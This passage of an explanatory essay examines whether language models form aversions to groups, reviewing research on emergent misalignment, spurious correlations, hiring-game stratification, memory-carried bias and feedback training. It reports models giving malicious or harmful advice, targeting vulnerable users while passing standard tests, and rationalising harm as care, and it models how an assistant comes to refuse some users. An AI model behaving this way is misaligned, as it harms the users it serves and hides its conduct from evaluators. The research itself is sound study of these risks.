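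Two remedies support the explanation. Rewriting the most disruptive texts so that each surprising word came after a gradual build-up reduced the spread by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in the other two models. Discarding the largest 8% of the weight changes reduced it by a median of 96% in PaLM 2. In both cases, the model still learned the original text.

### When a narrow lesson spreads

Whether a system forms a grudge depends partly on how broadly it generalizes what it learns. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

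Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. They also varied the proportion of bad data in sets of 6,000 examples. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong (1,500 examples), but the code had to be 75% insecure (4,500 examples). These results are therefore no evidence that three bad conversations could change a model's general behaviour.

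It does show that a model may learn something broader than its developer intended. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a reason. If every training example contains both the intended lesson and some other trait, such as a tone of voice, the model can't separate the two using the data alone. Suppose the phone company wants to teach its assistant to be brief with abusive customers, and all its examples are in the dialect. A rule of being brief with dialect speakers would then fit the examples as well as the intended rule.

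Researchers disagree about how the broader lesson forms. Wang and colleagues found internal features in GPT-4o that correspond to toxic or sarcastic characters. Strengthening these features made the original model misbehave, and suppressing them made the misaligned models behave better. They suggest that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a kind of character the model learned in pre-training. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea of a complete switch to an evil character. They measured how similar prompts were to the training data by comparing the activity each produced inside the model before fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of dataset and model, with models of 14 to 32 billion parameters, prompts closer to the training data tended to draw more harmful answers after fine-tuning (an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance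 and harm). Changing the format of the same content, for example from advice to code, cut the misalignment rate by about half on average.

Li and colleagues' result is more informative about group-level aversion. If bad behaviour spreads mainly to similar inputs, behaviour learned from abusive dialect speakers should spread to polite speakers of the same dialect, and perhaps to speakers of related dialects, before it reaches everyone else. A change that spread evenly to all customers would not be a grudge, because it would not widen the gap between dialect and standard English. None of these studies measured whether misbehaviour depended on a group marker.

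It is also uncertain how easily such a change can be reversed. Wang and colleagues needed only 120 examples of secure code to remove nearly all of the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) saw a similarly fast recovery in a 14-billion-parameter model that had learned to give risky financial advice. But the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared once they made the lengths similar. A company that tried to repair its assistant with a few long, friendly replies might therefore change the length of the assistant's answers more than its attitude to the customers.

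### What friendly conversations change

Yang and colleagues put their pattern only on images from one class, so the false rule gave the right answer every time the pattern appeared in training. But a dialect, a profession or a nationality also appears in conversations that go well, and each of those conversations is evidence against a false rule about the group.

The table compares three groups that each had three hostile conversations. Partial pooling uses the phone company's Beta(1, 19) prior. The last two columns use the simple model that starts at 5%, trained until its error stops falling. The first of these has no weight decay, and the second has a moderate amount (a penalty of half the squared weight).

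| Hostile conversations | Partial pooling | Simple model | Simple model with weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 17% | approaches 100% | 30% |
| 3 of 30 | 8% | 10% | 8% |
| 3 of 300 | 1.3% | 1% | 1.4% |

When the marker appears only in hostile conversations, training keeps pushing the simple model toward certainty that the marker means hostility. Weight decay acts like a prior and limits this, which is consistent with its success in Yang and colleagues' experiments. With 297 friendly conversations, all three methods reach about the same answer. The group's hostility rate is then below the company's average of 5%, so the marker now predicts a better conversation than usual.

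No published experiment seems to have made exactly this comparison in a neural network, but studies of contradictory training data suggest the same conclusion. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small language models on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the wrong solutions followed a consistent rule, the models assigned the correct one 43.5% to 48.8% of the two solutions' combined probability, close to the even split in the data. When the errors were random, the largest of these models, with 86 million parameters, assigned the correct solution 59% of that probability. The models mostly reproduced the frequencies in their training data and did not filter out a false rule merely because it was false.

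In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained larger models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, on biographies of invented people. Half of these people had two biographies that disagreed about a fact such as their university. The models stayed uncertain between the two versions of that fact, while models that had seen only one version became confident. Both studies used an even split, so we can only infer that a network would also follow a ratio of 3 to 297.

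In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared training sets in which 10% or 90% of the examples had a misleading feature. The models often, but not always, did worse when trained on the 90% sets.

### When friendly conversations fail to protect a group

A friendly conversation can correct the network only if it is in the training data. If the phone company trains only on complaints and flagged conversations, the network can't distinguish a group with 3 bad conversations in 300 from a group with 3 in 3. Training on customer ratings causes a similar problem if satisfied customers rarely leave them.

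A few friendly examples may also fail to correct the false rule. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) studied models large enough to fit every training example. When only a small fraction of the examples went against a spurious feature, the models kept using the feature and memorised the exceptions. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces this memorising to a small number of neurons and finds that it carries over poorly to new cases. In this way, an assistant could learn to treat one friendly speaker of a dialect well, as a special case, and still be curt with the next.

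The order of the conversations also matters. In the simple model, with a single pass through the data, 297 friendly conversations lower the prediction from 5% to 0.6%. If the three hostile ones come afterwards, they raise it to only 2.6%, compared with 17% for a group new to the model. Earlier friendly conversations therefore partly protect the model against a few hostile ones. But this protection has limits in language models, because Sun and colleagues' models had already learned what colour sand is and still changed their answers.

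Finally, a neural network can learn a rule about a small subgroup from a few examples, even when it has many examples of the larger group. The dialect may appear in thousands of friendly conversations, while only three conversations combine it with a nurse's vocabulary and a question about night-time calls, and all three are hostile. The network can learn to link this combination to hostility, and friendly conversations with other dialect speakers would only partly contradict that link.

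### Which groups are most exposed

Groups whose marker is rare in the training data are most at risk, because chance can easily give them a one-sided record. Training data contain huge numbers of rare place names, trade terms and spellings. If 5% of conversations are hostile and 100,000 markers each appear in three conversations, about 12 of those markers would appear only in hostile ones by chance.

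The risk is probably greater if the marker is also easy to detect. Yang and colleagues' networks learned a pattern spread over the whole image more readily than a small mark in one place. By analogy, a dialect that affects the spelling of many words in every message should be easier to learn than a profession the customer mentions once. Speakers of a small, distinctive dialect are therefore probably at greater risk than people who write in standard English, both because there are fewer of them and because their dialect is easier to detect.

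The usual ways of balancing groups during training are hard to apply here because the developer must first know which rare feature to balance. It may be easier to control when the system is retrained. Suppose the phone company opens in a new region and has three conversations in the first week, all hostile. If it retrains its assistant then, all three of its examples of the local dialect will be hostile. If it waits until 300 customers have written, those three will make up 1% of the examples.

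## Do language models form new judgements about groups within a conversation?

Through in-context learning, a language model can act immediately on a conversation's record of how members of different groups turned out. In a hiring game that Wu and colleagues ran, language models sorted four equally capable groups into different kinds of job more sharply than people did. However, the models seem mostly to have repeated choices that had worked, rather than held failures against a group.

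### Forty hires in Toma City

The game comes from an experiment that Bai, Griffiths and Fiske ran with people. The player acts as a hiring consultant in Toma City and fills 40 jobs, one at a time. The jobs fall into four categories, based on how much warmth and competence people associate with them. Doctors and teachers rank high on both, lawyers and managers only on competence, childcare aides and receptionists only on warmth, and janitors and dishwashers on neither.

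Four new people apply for each job, one each from the Tufa, the Aima, the Reku and the Weki. The player hires one, learns whether the hire was a success, and earns a point if it was. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the player doesn't know this. When a language model plays, each choice and its result become part of the conversation, so by the last round the model has a record of 39 earlier hires.

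Wu and colleagues measured the sorting with a *stratification index*, which is based on the entropy of each group's jobs:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p.

Here p is the share of the group's hires that fall into a category, and the sum covers the four categories. The entropy is 2 if the group has equally many hires in every category and 0 if it has them all in one. The index for a game is

stratification index = 2 − average entropy,

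where groups with more hires count for more in the average. It runs from 0, when every group does an even mix of jobs, to 2, when every group does only one kind. A group with 80% of its hires in one category and the rest divided equally among the other three has an entropy of 1.04, so it would contribute 0.96.

| Player | Stratification index | Share of a group's hires in its main category |
|---|---|---|
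| Random hiring | 0.25 | – |
| People | 0.84 | 76% |
| Frontier models (average) | 1.39 | 90% |
| o3 | 1.83 | 98% |

The last column shows what each index value would mean if every group had one main category and an even spread over the others. Random hiring scores 0.25 rather than 0 because each group gets only about ten jobs, and ten random jobs rarely divide evenly among the categories.

OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model that reasons at length before it answers, scored highest. Within a family of models, newer and larger versions generally sorted more. Newer models do better on standard bias tests, but those tests ask one question at a time, so they can't detect a bias that takes several rounds to form.

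The sorting also occurred outside this game, with average scores of 1.13 when models assigned refugees to Canadian cities and 1.26 when they assigned conscripts to military branches. It persisted when GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash worked as agents that made each hire through a software tool, with scores of 1.11 and 1.42.

### Where the pattern came from

Early results probably caused the sorting of the invented groups, because the pattern varied from game to game. When Wu and colleagues replaced them with white, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, and used jobs that Americans associate with these groups, the sorting was about as strong, but the pattern was mostly the same in each game. The index of variation between games fell from an average of 0.52 for the invented groups to between 0.14 and 0.30 for the real ones. Stereotypes from training therefore largely determined which jobs the real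 groups got.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether models had preferences from the start. They gave five models single vacancies, with no earlier results, and pooled 400 choices for each model and prompt. The scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.23, all below the 0.25 expected from random hiring over 40 choices. That comparison is too generous, because chance has less effect over 400 choices, where random hiring would score only about 0.02. The highest score came from Claude Sonnet 4 answering without reasoning, which was also the case where the pattern varied least between games. Some models probably began with mild preferences, at least for particular jobs, but these were far too weak to explain a score of 1.39.

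The instructions may also have encouraged the sorting. They say that "jobs may require different kinds of skills", and the player knows only each applicant's group, so anything the player learns from the results has to be about groups.

### What made the models sort less

Wu and colleagues tested this last point in the refugee game by adding a randomly chosen age, education or both to each applicant's description. Adding age lowered the index by 0.43 on average, education by 0.59, and both by 0.70. Most models then came close to random assignment, but the index stayed at around 0.7 for Gemini and Claude. Less relevant details helped less. Hair colour lowered the index by 0.25, the shape of a tattoo by 0.44, and both by 0.42.

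The phone company's assistant usually has more information about a customer than their dialect, so a game that identifies applicants only by group probably overstates the risk. However, the index measures only sorting by ethnic group, so it would miss a model that stopped attributing failures to ethnicity and started attributing them to age.

Wu and colleagues also tried changing how the models answer. Asking for written reasoning before each choice helped somewhat. In the version with real ethnic groups, it lowered GPT-4o's score from 1.52 to 1.21 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 1.41 to 1.29. They also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Neither change came close to removing the sorting. A higher temperature makes individual choices noisier, but it doesn't prompt the model to test how a neglected group would do.

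Appeals to fairness each reduced the sorting sometimes, but far less than rewarding variety did. The researchers tried adding "Try to be fair in your decisions" to the instructions, describing Toma City as a place that values diversity, and telling the model it was an assistant that valued equality and fairness. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to play after the statement about its own values.

The payment was a bonus for each hire of

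1 / (1 + number of earlier hires from the same group in that job category).

The first Tufa hired in a category therefore earns an extra point, the second earns half a point, and the third earns a third of a point. The bonuses for a category's ten jobs add up to 2.9 points if the player gives them all to one group, and 6.7 if the player divides them as evenly as possible among the four groups. Over the whole game, hiring evenly earns about 15 points more, which is a lot when successful hires bring in only 36 on average.

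With this bonus, almost every model except Gemini hired more evenly than random hiring would, and more evenly than people who played for the same bonus. A model can do this by rotating through the groups. The models could therefore hire evenly when rewarded for it, but they may still have believed that the groups differed. In a version where the groups really did differ, with each suited to one category of job, the bonus lowered the rate of successful hires because it penalised correct choices.

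### Favouritism or aversion?

Sorting of this kind can arise without any bad encounter. A player who hires one successful Tufa lawyer has a reason to choose another Tufa for the next legal job, just as the simulated learners kept returning to a group that had helped them. The Aima then lose out even though none of them has failed. In *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On*, Yildirim (2026) quotes the researchers' explanation that a stronger model "may favor candidates from a group if earlier assignments of similar jobs succeeded".

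A simple calculation supports this reading. A player who picks a group at random for each category and never changes it would score about 1.3 on average, even though two or more categories sometimes go to the same group, which lowers the index. The models averaged 1.39, so sticking with an early choice could account for nearly all of their average. It can't account for o3's score of 1.83, which requires almost every group to have a category of its own. That would happen by chance in only 9% of games. Perhaps o3 assumed that each group had a speciality and looked for it.

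Sticking with an early choice also doesn't lower the player's expected score. All applicants succeed 90% of the time, so every strategy earns 36 points on average, and the models had no incentive to hire more evenly until the researchers added the bonus. The sorting is still unfair to applicants, because a Weki who would make a good doctor may only ever get work as a janitor.

The index would also miss the kind of aversion that the phone company has to worry about, because it measures whether groups do different kinds of work, not whether one group gets fewer jobs of every kind. If a player gave every job to the Tufa and none to anyone else, the Tufa's jobs would have the same mix as the vacancies, and the index would be close to 0.

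In the main game, about four of 40 hires failed. Wu and colleagues repeated it with a success rate of 10%, so about 36 failed. Sorting weakened, particularly when models reasoned first, whereas it should have strengthened if bad outcomes drove it. Llama 4 Maverick scored 1.23 without reasoning and 0.31 with it. Only GPT-4o without reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning fell below the score for random hiring, so some sorting usually remained.

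This result counts against a grudge as the main cause but doesn't rule one out. When every group fails most of the time, a player that avoids a group after each failure will soon have avoided all four, and will again have no reason to prefer one over another. A fairer test would let one group fail early while the others succeed, then measure how long the model takes to hire from that group again.

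The weakening was also partly due to giving every job the same 10% success rate. When the researchers instead used the rates GPT-4o had estimated for the general population, which ranged from 6% to 87% across jobs, GPT-4o scored 0.82 without reasoning and 0.60 with it. This version is more like real workplaces, which have both easy and hard jobs.

### When the groups really differ

The sorting leads to worse hiring when some groups are better at some jobs. Wu and colleagues gave each group a 90% success rate in one category of job, and 85%, 80% and 75% in the other three. After 40 hires, they asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash which group was most likely to succeed in a job from each category. The models named the best group 26.3% of the time and the worst 23.3%, while guessing would give 25% for each. Extending the game to 80 hires and telling the models about the extra rounds made no significant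 difference. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models were too easily influenced by early results to explore properly.

The task was very hard, however. Forty rounds provide about ten jobs per category, so a player who divided them equally would see only two or three results for each group in each category, too few to distinguish a 90% success rate from a 75% one. Such a player would name the best group about a third of the time after 40 rounds and about 39% of the time after 80. These figures are a better benchmark for the models' 26% than a perfect score, though the models fell short of both. The shortfall is clearest in the longer game, where the extra evidence would have helped an even-handed player but did not help the models.

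So the hiring game meets some of the tests for a grudge. The models acquired their pattern from experience, applied it to new applicants who had done nothing, and kept it for the rest of the game. But the game doesn't show that bad encounters caused the pattern, or that any group was treated worse overall. Nobody in Toma City was hostile to the models, and a failed hire only meant missing a point.

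### Choosing a teammate from two groups

A second experiment is closer to the original research on illusory correlation. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a version of Hamilton and Gifford's task with animals. The statements described acts such as sharing winter nuts with an elderly turtle or stealing a berry from the market. As in the original study, the larger group had 18 good acts and 8 bad ones, and the smaller group had 9 good and 4 bad.

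Each model then chose which group to take a teammate from. It did this 100 times, with the statements in a new random order each time, and 99 people did the same task once each. On average, the models chose the smaller group 15% of the time, compared with 46% for people. The models' rates ranged from 4% for GPT-3.5 to 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, with GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the study, at 12%.

In a similar task about two companies, one with 24 news items and the other with 12, the gap was much smaller. The models invested in the smaller company 31% of the time, and people did so 40% of the time. GPT-5.2's rate of 43% did not differ significantly from an even split, and Gemma 2 9B preferred the smaller company.

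Mai and colleagues treat 50% as the neutral result, because the share of good behaviour is the same in both groups, and they count any significant shortfall as an illusion. But a choice between two groups shows only which one seems better, not by how much. With a flat prior, the estimated rate of good behaviour is slightly higher for the larger group (67.9% against 66.7%), so a rational chooser would pick it every time and score 0%. By that standard, the models' 15% is closer to the rational score than people's 46%.

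A chooser who pulled both estimates towards the overall average would rate the two groups exactly equal, so any choice would be equally good, including always picking the larger group. The difference between 15% and 46% therefore doesn't show that models estimate a bigger gap between the groups than people do. Models may estimate an equally small gap and act on it more consistently.

The researchers' controls give another reason to doubt the 50% baseline. Both groups had 13 statements and the same share of good behaviour, so neither should have had an advantage. Yet GPT-4o chose the formerly smaller group only 37% of the time and GPT-5.2 only 41%. Something else must have counted slightly against that group, perhaps its label or the particular statements about it. The other two models in this control, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-14B, chose it about half the time (52% and 48%).

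### When the smaller group behaves better

Another control provides stronger evidence of a mistake. Mai and colleagues removed two good acts from the larger group, leaving it with 16 good and 8 bad. The smaller group kept its 9 good and 4 bad, so it now had a higher proportion of good acts. The table shows which group a chooser should prefer under several ways of judging.

| Way of judging | Larger group | Smaller group | Preferred group |
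|---|---|---|---|
| Share of good acts | 66.7% | 69.2% | Smaller |
| Flat prior | 65.4% | 66.7% | Smaller |
| Prior worth 20 acts, centred on the overall average | 67.1% | 68.2% | Smaller |
| Prior worth 20 acts, centred on 50% | 59.1% | 57.6% | Larger |
| Good acts minus bad acts | 8 | 5 | Larger |
| Number of good acts | 16 | 9 | Larger |

A flat prior could justify the models' choices in the main task, but here it favours the smaller group. GPT-4o chose that group only 22% of the time, Llama 3 8B 28%, GPT-5.2 31% and Qwen2.5-14B 35%. Each rate is 10 to 24 percentage points lower than the same model's rate in the control with equal numbers of statements, so the extra statements about the larger group affected the choice even after allowing for the models' other preferences.

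Favouring the larger group can still be defended as rational, but only with a particular kind of prior. A prior centred on 50% favours the larger group once it is equivalent to more than about five imagined acts, because it pulls the smaller group's estimate down further. That prior is not extreme for someone who knows nothing about animal communities, but it is harder to justify for someone who has just seen that about two thirds of all the behaviour was good. If the prior is centred on that overall average, the smaller group has the higher estimate however strong the prior is.

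The mistake is small in one sense, since the groups differ by only 2.5 percentage points. The models made it when one group had more statements than the other, but they could use proportions when the numbers were equal. With 13 statements about each group, 9 good ones for one group and 7 for the other, they chose the better group between 61% and 80% of the time.

The models' written explanations suggest why. The models often judged a group to be better because it had more good statements, or described a general impression without counting. This resembles Smith's account of the human illusion, in which people compare totals when they should compare shares. Such explanations are weak evidence about what goes on inside a model, but the models' choices are consistent with them.

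Mai and colleagues also tried to correct the models by asking them to think step by step. This helped, but their average was still about 20 percentage points below people's. The researchers then gave three small models a more specific reminder to count the good and bad statements and compare the proportions. With this reminder, a version of DeepSeek-R1 chose the smaller group 50% of the time, up from 28%. Llama 8B rose only from 17% to 25%, and Gemma from 11% to 24%.

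The researchers then directly adjusted the ten internal features that the reminder had affected most, while the models wrote their answers. This raised Llama's rate from 17% to 35%. But adjusting ten random features raised it to 29%, so much of the improvement may have come from disturbing the model rather than correcting its reasoning.

None of this amounts to a grudge either. The model judges the smaller group less favourably because it has seen less good behaviour from it, not because it gives the group's bad behaviour extra weight. An assistant that compared total numbers of friendly messages could still treat the phone company's dialect speakers worse than its speakers of standard English, who would have sent more of them.

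None of the three controls included a version in which most acts were bad, which would help separate the explanations. A model that counts only good acts would still favour the larger group. A model that subtracts bad acts from good ones would switch to the smaller group, because the larger one would have the bigger deficit. A model that treats a few bad acts by a small group as especially informative would keep rejecting that group.

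### Agents that rate their colleagues

Judgements may also spread when several models talk to one another. In *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced*, Guo and Xu (2026) simulated a workplace whose employees were language-model agents known only by numbers. In each round, every agent received a random task, such as data science or truck driving, and had an 80% chance of success whatever the task. The system announced the results, and the agents discussed them. In some runs, another agent later became the boss and assigned the tasks. At the end, the agents judged which jobs suited each colleague.

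Within a single run, the models often came to associate a numbered colleague strongly with one job. Averaged over all runs, the associations were nearly even, so no number was consistently tied to a particular job. When Guo and Xu replaced the numbers with descriptions of age, sex and appearance, the models showed consistent preferences, as they did with real ethnic groups in the hiring game.

Guo and Xu report that having a boss made the stereotypes stronger. They measured role stereotyping by multiplying the share of an agent's associations that fall into its main category by the natural logarithm of the number of categories. This index averaged about 0.7 with random tasks and 0.9 with a boss. With four categories, this means the main category held about 50% of the associations with random tasks and about 65% with a boss.

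That increase has an innocent explanation. If a boss keeps giving one agent data-science tasks and 80% of them succeed, its colleagues have evidence that it can do data science and no comparable evidence about other jobs. They would be wrong only if they inferred that it couldn't do those jobs. The boss's habit of repeating an early assignment is harder to justify, and it resembles what the models did in Toma City.

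Some of the other evidence is weaker. Guo and Xu used a language model to judge from each run's logs whether the agents had formed stereotypes. It labelled 98% to 100% of runs as showing stereotypes, with or without a boss. Because almost every run got the same label, these results can't show what makes stereotypes more or less likely. The comparison also had no condition in which stereotypes were clearly absent.

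More fundamentally, these agents formed opinions about individuals rather than groups. Colleagues who judged one agent a poor driver did not extend that opinion to others, because the agents had no group in common. To test for group-level aversion, the researchers would have to divide the agents into visible teams and see whether one agent's failures led to its teammates getting less work.

### Judgements saved for later conversations

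A judgement formed in Toma City disappears when the conversation ends, but it could persist if an assistant saved its conclusions and consulted them the next time it had to choose. *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (2026) examines how this can happen with prejudices that come from users. People often present a prejudice as personal history, so it looks like ordinary information about their lives, and an assistant with long-term memory keeps taking it in.

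A landlord might tell an assistant about three bad tenants, mentioning each time that the tenant was a student from a particular country. Months later, the landlord asks the same assistant to rank a set of rental applications. The memory system searches for notes relevant to the request, finds the ones about the three tenants, and adds them to the conversation. A new applicant from that country could then get a lower ranking, even though nobody asked the assistant to consider nationality.

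In this example, the landlord had the bad encounters, not the assistant, but the effect on the applicant is the same. A judgement based on a few people affects someone who had nothing to do with them, and it persists after the conversation in which it began.

Stored notes can affect an agent's choices even when they are irrelevant to the task. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* describes how notes about a user's thrift or impatience in private life can shift the settings an agent later chooses for a software tool. These settings affect performance, security or regulatory compliance. The work concerns memories of one user and that user's own requests. It makes it more plausible that a note about hostile dialect speakers would affect how an assistant handles a polite speaker's contract, but it doesn't demonstrate this.

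How an assistant words its notes would also matter. Suppose the phone company's assistant records that three of three conversations with dialect speakers were hostile. With the company's Beta(1, 19) prior, the estimated risk that the next one will be hostile is 17%. Adding 30 civil conversations to the count lowers the estimate to 4/53, or 7.5%. But if the assistant saves only that dialect speakers tend to be hostile, it has no counts to update. A later conversation can contradict the note, but the assistant can't tell whether the note was based on three conversations or 3,000.

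Notes also tend to record what was unusual, so a memory file can leave out ordinary conversations, as a file of complaints does. A search of it might return three lines about dialect speakers who swore and none about civil conversations. If the company's assistants all share one file, those three lines could come up in a conversation with any speaker of the dialect, even if that assistant has never dealt with one before.

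## Could training on user feedback turn hostile users into an aversion to their group?

Training on user feedback changes weights that all users share, so ratings from a few hostile people could worsen the service that polite members of their group receive. If someone rates every reply equally low, their ratings cancel out on average because they don't favor one reply over another. The main danger comes from hostile users who rate full answers lower than refusals, because training then rewards the assistant for refusing.

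### Why uniformly bad ratings cancel out

Much of the reinforcement learning used on language models builds on the *policy gradient*, a rule that adjusts the weights after each reply:

change in weights = learning rate × reward × ∇ log π(reply | message).

Here π(reply | message) is the probability the model gave to the reply it wrote, and ∇ log π is the direction of weight change that makes that reply more probable. A positive reward moves the weights in that direction, and a negative reward moves them the opposite way.

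Suppose the phone company's assistant can only give a full answer or refuse, and training adjusts a single score. The probability of a full answer is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). The policy gradient then changes the score by

- learning rate × reward × (1 − p) after a full answer
- −learning rate × reward × p after a refusal.

Weighting each case by how often it happens gives

average change = learning rate × p × (1 − p) × (reward for a full answer − reward for a refusal).

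The average effect of training depends only on the difference between the rewards for full answers and refusals. If the probability p of a full answer is 90% and the learning rate is 1, a customer who always gives −1 lowers the score for full answers by 0.1 after each full answer and raises it by 0.9 after each refusal. Full answers are nine times as common, so the changes average zero. The same holds for millions of possible replies. Their probabilities always add up to 1, so giving them all the same reward doesn't make any of them more likely on average.

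A group doesn't lose out on average merely because its members rate harshly. The same is true when a second model predicts the ratings. If that model learns that dialect speakers leave lower ratings whatever the assistant writes, it lowers the predicted rating of every possible reply to them by the same amount, so the best reply still ranks first. The model would do harm only if it learned that dialect speakers rate full answers in particular lower.

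But the cancellation holds only on average, and three conversations are a small sample. With p at 90%, the assistant gives all three hostile customers a full answer in 73% of cases. One update then lowers the score by 0.3, which reduces the probability of a full answer from 90% to 87%. In the other 27% of cases, at least one refusal gets a bad rating and the score rises. Most copies of the assistant would therefore become slightly more likely to refuse, while the rest would become much less likely to.

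Many training methods reduce this noise by subtracting the reward the system predicted, called a baseline, from the reward it received. If the system already predicts −1 from these customers, a rating of −1 leaves a difference of zero, and the system learns nothing from it. A system that has never been trained on the dialect would predict an ordinary rating, so the baseline wouldn't help much.

Training repeatedly on the same conversations is worse. The cancellation requires fresh replies from the current model, but the log still contains three full answers and no refusals. Each pass lowers the score by more than the last, and after five passes the probability of a full answer is 22%. A learning rate of 1 makes this unrealistically fast, and developers usually penalise a model for moving far from its starting point, but smaller steps still produce an error in the same direction.

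### When refusing earns more

Suppose hostile customers rate a full answer −1 and a refusal 0. If p is the probability of a full answer, the average change in the score is −1 × learning rate × p × (1 − p). This is negative for any p between 0 and 1, so more data no longer helps. With a learning rate of 1, it takes about 14 such conversations on average to bring p from 90% to below 50%.

An assistant can avoid a −1 rating by withdrawing, even if the angry customer doesn't prefer a refusal. If the assistant ends the conversation or passes it to a colleague, the customer may never see the rating screen, and the company may record the missing rating as 0.

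The effect can also go the other way, because it depends less on how angry people are than on which replies they rate lowest. If hostile customers give −1 to a refusal and −0.5 to a full answer, the same rule trains the assistant to make more effort with them.

Ratings from polite customers push towards full answers. If these customers give +1 to a full answer and −1 to a refusal, each of their ratings has twice the influence of a hostile one. But satisfied customers often leave no rating. Suppose only one in 20 polite customers leaves a rating, while every hostile customer who gets a full answer does. In a group of 30 with 3 hostile customers, the hostile ones push towards refusal with a total strength of 3, and the 27 polite ones push towards full answers with a strength of 27 × 2 / 20, or 2.7. Training then narrowly favours refusal, even though 90% of the group is polite. With these numbers,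 it favours refusal once more than about 9% of a group is hostile, so a group with the company's ordinary rate of 5% would still get full answers.

### How polite customers come to share the penalty

That calculation assumes the assistant treats everyone in the group alike. A more capable model could learn to refuse only abusive messages. How far it learns to do this depends on which features of the conversation training links to the negative feedback.

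For example, the assistant's score could be the sum of three weights, one for customers in general, one for the dialect and one for abusive language. A conversation with an abusive customer who speaks the dialect moves all three equally. If such conversations have lowered each weight by 1, the probability of a full answer changes as follows.

| Customer | Before | After hostile conversations | After other customers restore the general weight |
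|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive, dialect | 90% | 31% | 55% |
| Polite, dialect | 90% | 55% | 77% |
| Polite, standard English | 90% | 77% | 90% |

The last column shows a group-level aversion, with polite dialect speakers getting fewer full answers than equally polite speakers of standard English. Ratings from abusive customers who write in standard English would shift some of the negative weight from the dialect to the abuse. Ratings from polite dialect speakers would correct the dialect's weight directly, but only if those customers leave ratings.

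OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless habit that spread beyond the situation where training rewarded it. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI traced much of this to rewards for a playful "Nerdy" personality. The rewards applied only when that personality was on, yet the creatures became more common by nearly the same proportion when it was off. Developers' reuse of the models' outputs as training data may have strengthened the habit, so shared weights may not fully explain the spread. A habit of refusing could spread in the same way.

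### Learning from a thumb

Ordinary users rarely compare two replies to the same message. They see one reply and may press thumbs up or thumbs down. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a training method from 2024 named after the two psychologists, can learn from such single judgements. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, write the quantity that it minimises, called the loss, as the average over all rated replies of

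1 − σ(f × β × (r − z₀)).

The rating f is +1 for a thumbs up and −1 for a thumbs down. To get r, divide the reply's probability under the current model by its probability under a fixed reference model, usually the one training started from, and take the logarithm. r is positive if training has made the reply more probable. z₀ measures how far the model has drifted from the reference overall, β sets how quickly the loss responds to changes in r and z₀, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

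The loss falls when a reply that got a thumbs up becomes more probable, or when one that got a thumbs down becomes less probable. The loss curve flattens at both ends, so a reply has little further influence on training once its probability has changed a lot.

Uniformly bad ratings also produce no change on average at the start of KTO, because every reply then has r = 0 and counts equally. Once the model has moved away from the reference, replies no longer count exactly equally, and several passes over the same log cause the problem described above.

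### When 2% of users reward bad behaviour

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns when some users reward harmful replies. They used KTO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already undergone safety training. The users were simulated, and in most settings the same type of model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10.

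In each round of training, the researchers ran thousands of new conversations with the latest version of the model, counted the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, and made one training pass over those two sets. They continued until the ratings stopped rising.

In one of the four settings, users told a therapy chatbot about problems such as gambling, drinking or violent urges. When all the users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to give it within a few rounds. In one conversation, it praised a pharmacist's plan to pay for her gambling by selling medicine from work.

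Williams and colleagues then mixed two kinds of user. One kind still rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour, while the other wanted to be talked out of it. A short profile at the start of each conversation implied that users of the first kind were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to give harmful replies to those users while behaving appropriately with nearly everyone else. According to the researchers' blog post, also called *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the model treated the first kind of user almost equally badly whatever their share of the population.

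Standard tests did not detect the change. The researchers gave the trained models two tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and one of toxic language. Models trained with 2% of such users scored no differently from the original model. Nothing in the test questions marked the person asking as one of the 2%, so the models had no cue to behave badly. A general politeness test would fail to detect an aversion to a dialect for the same reason, unless some of its questions were in that dialect.

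The model's explanations would not have helped much either. When Williams and colleagues asked a version trained on a user pool that was 10% such users to write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. An assistant that had learned to refuse dialect speakers might similarly describe each refusal as caution.

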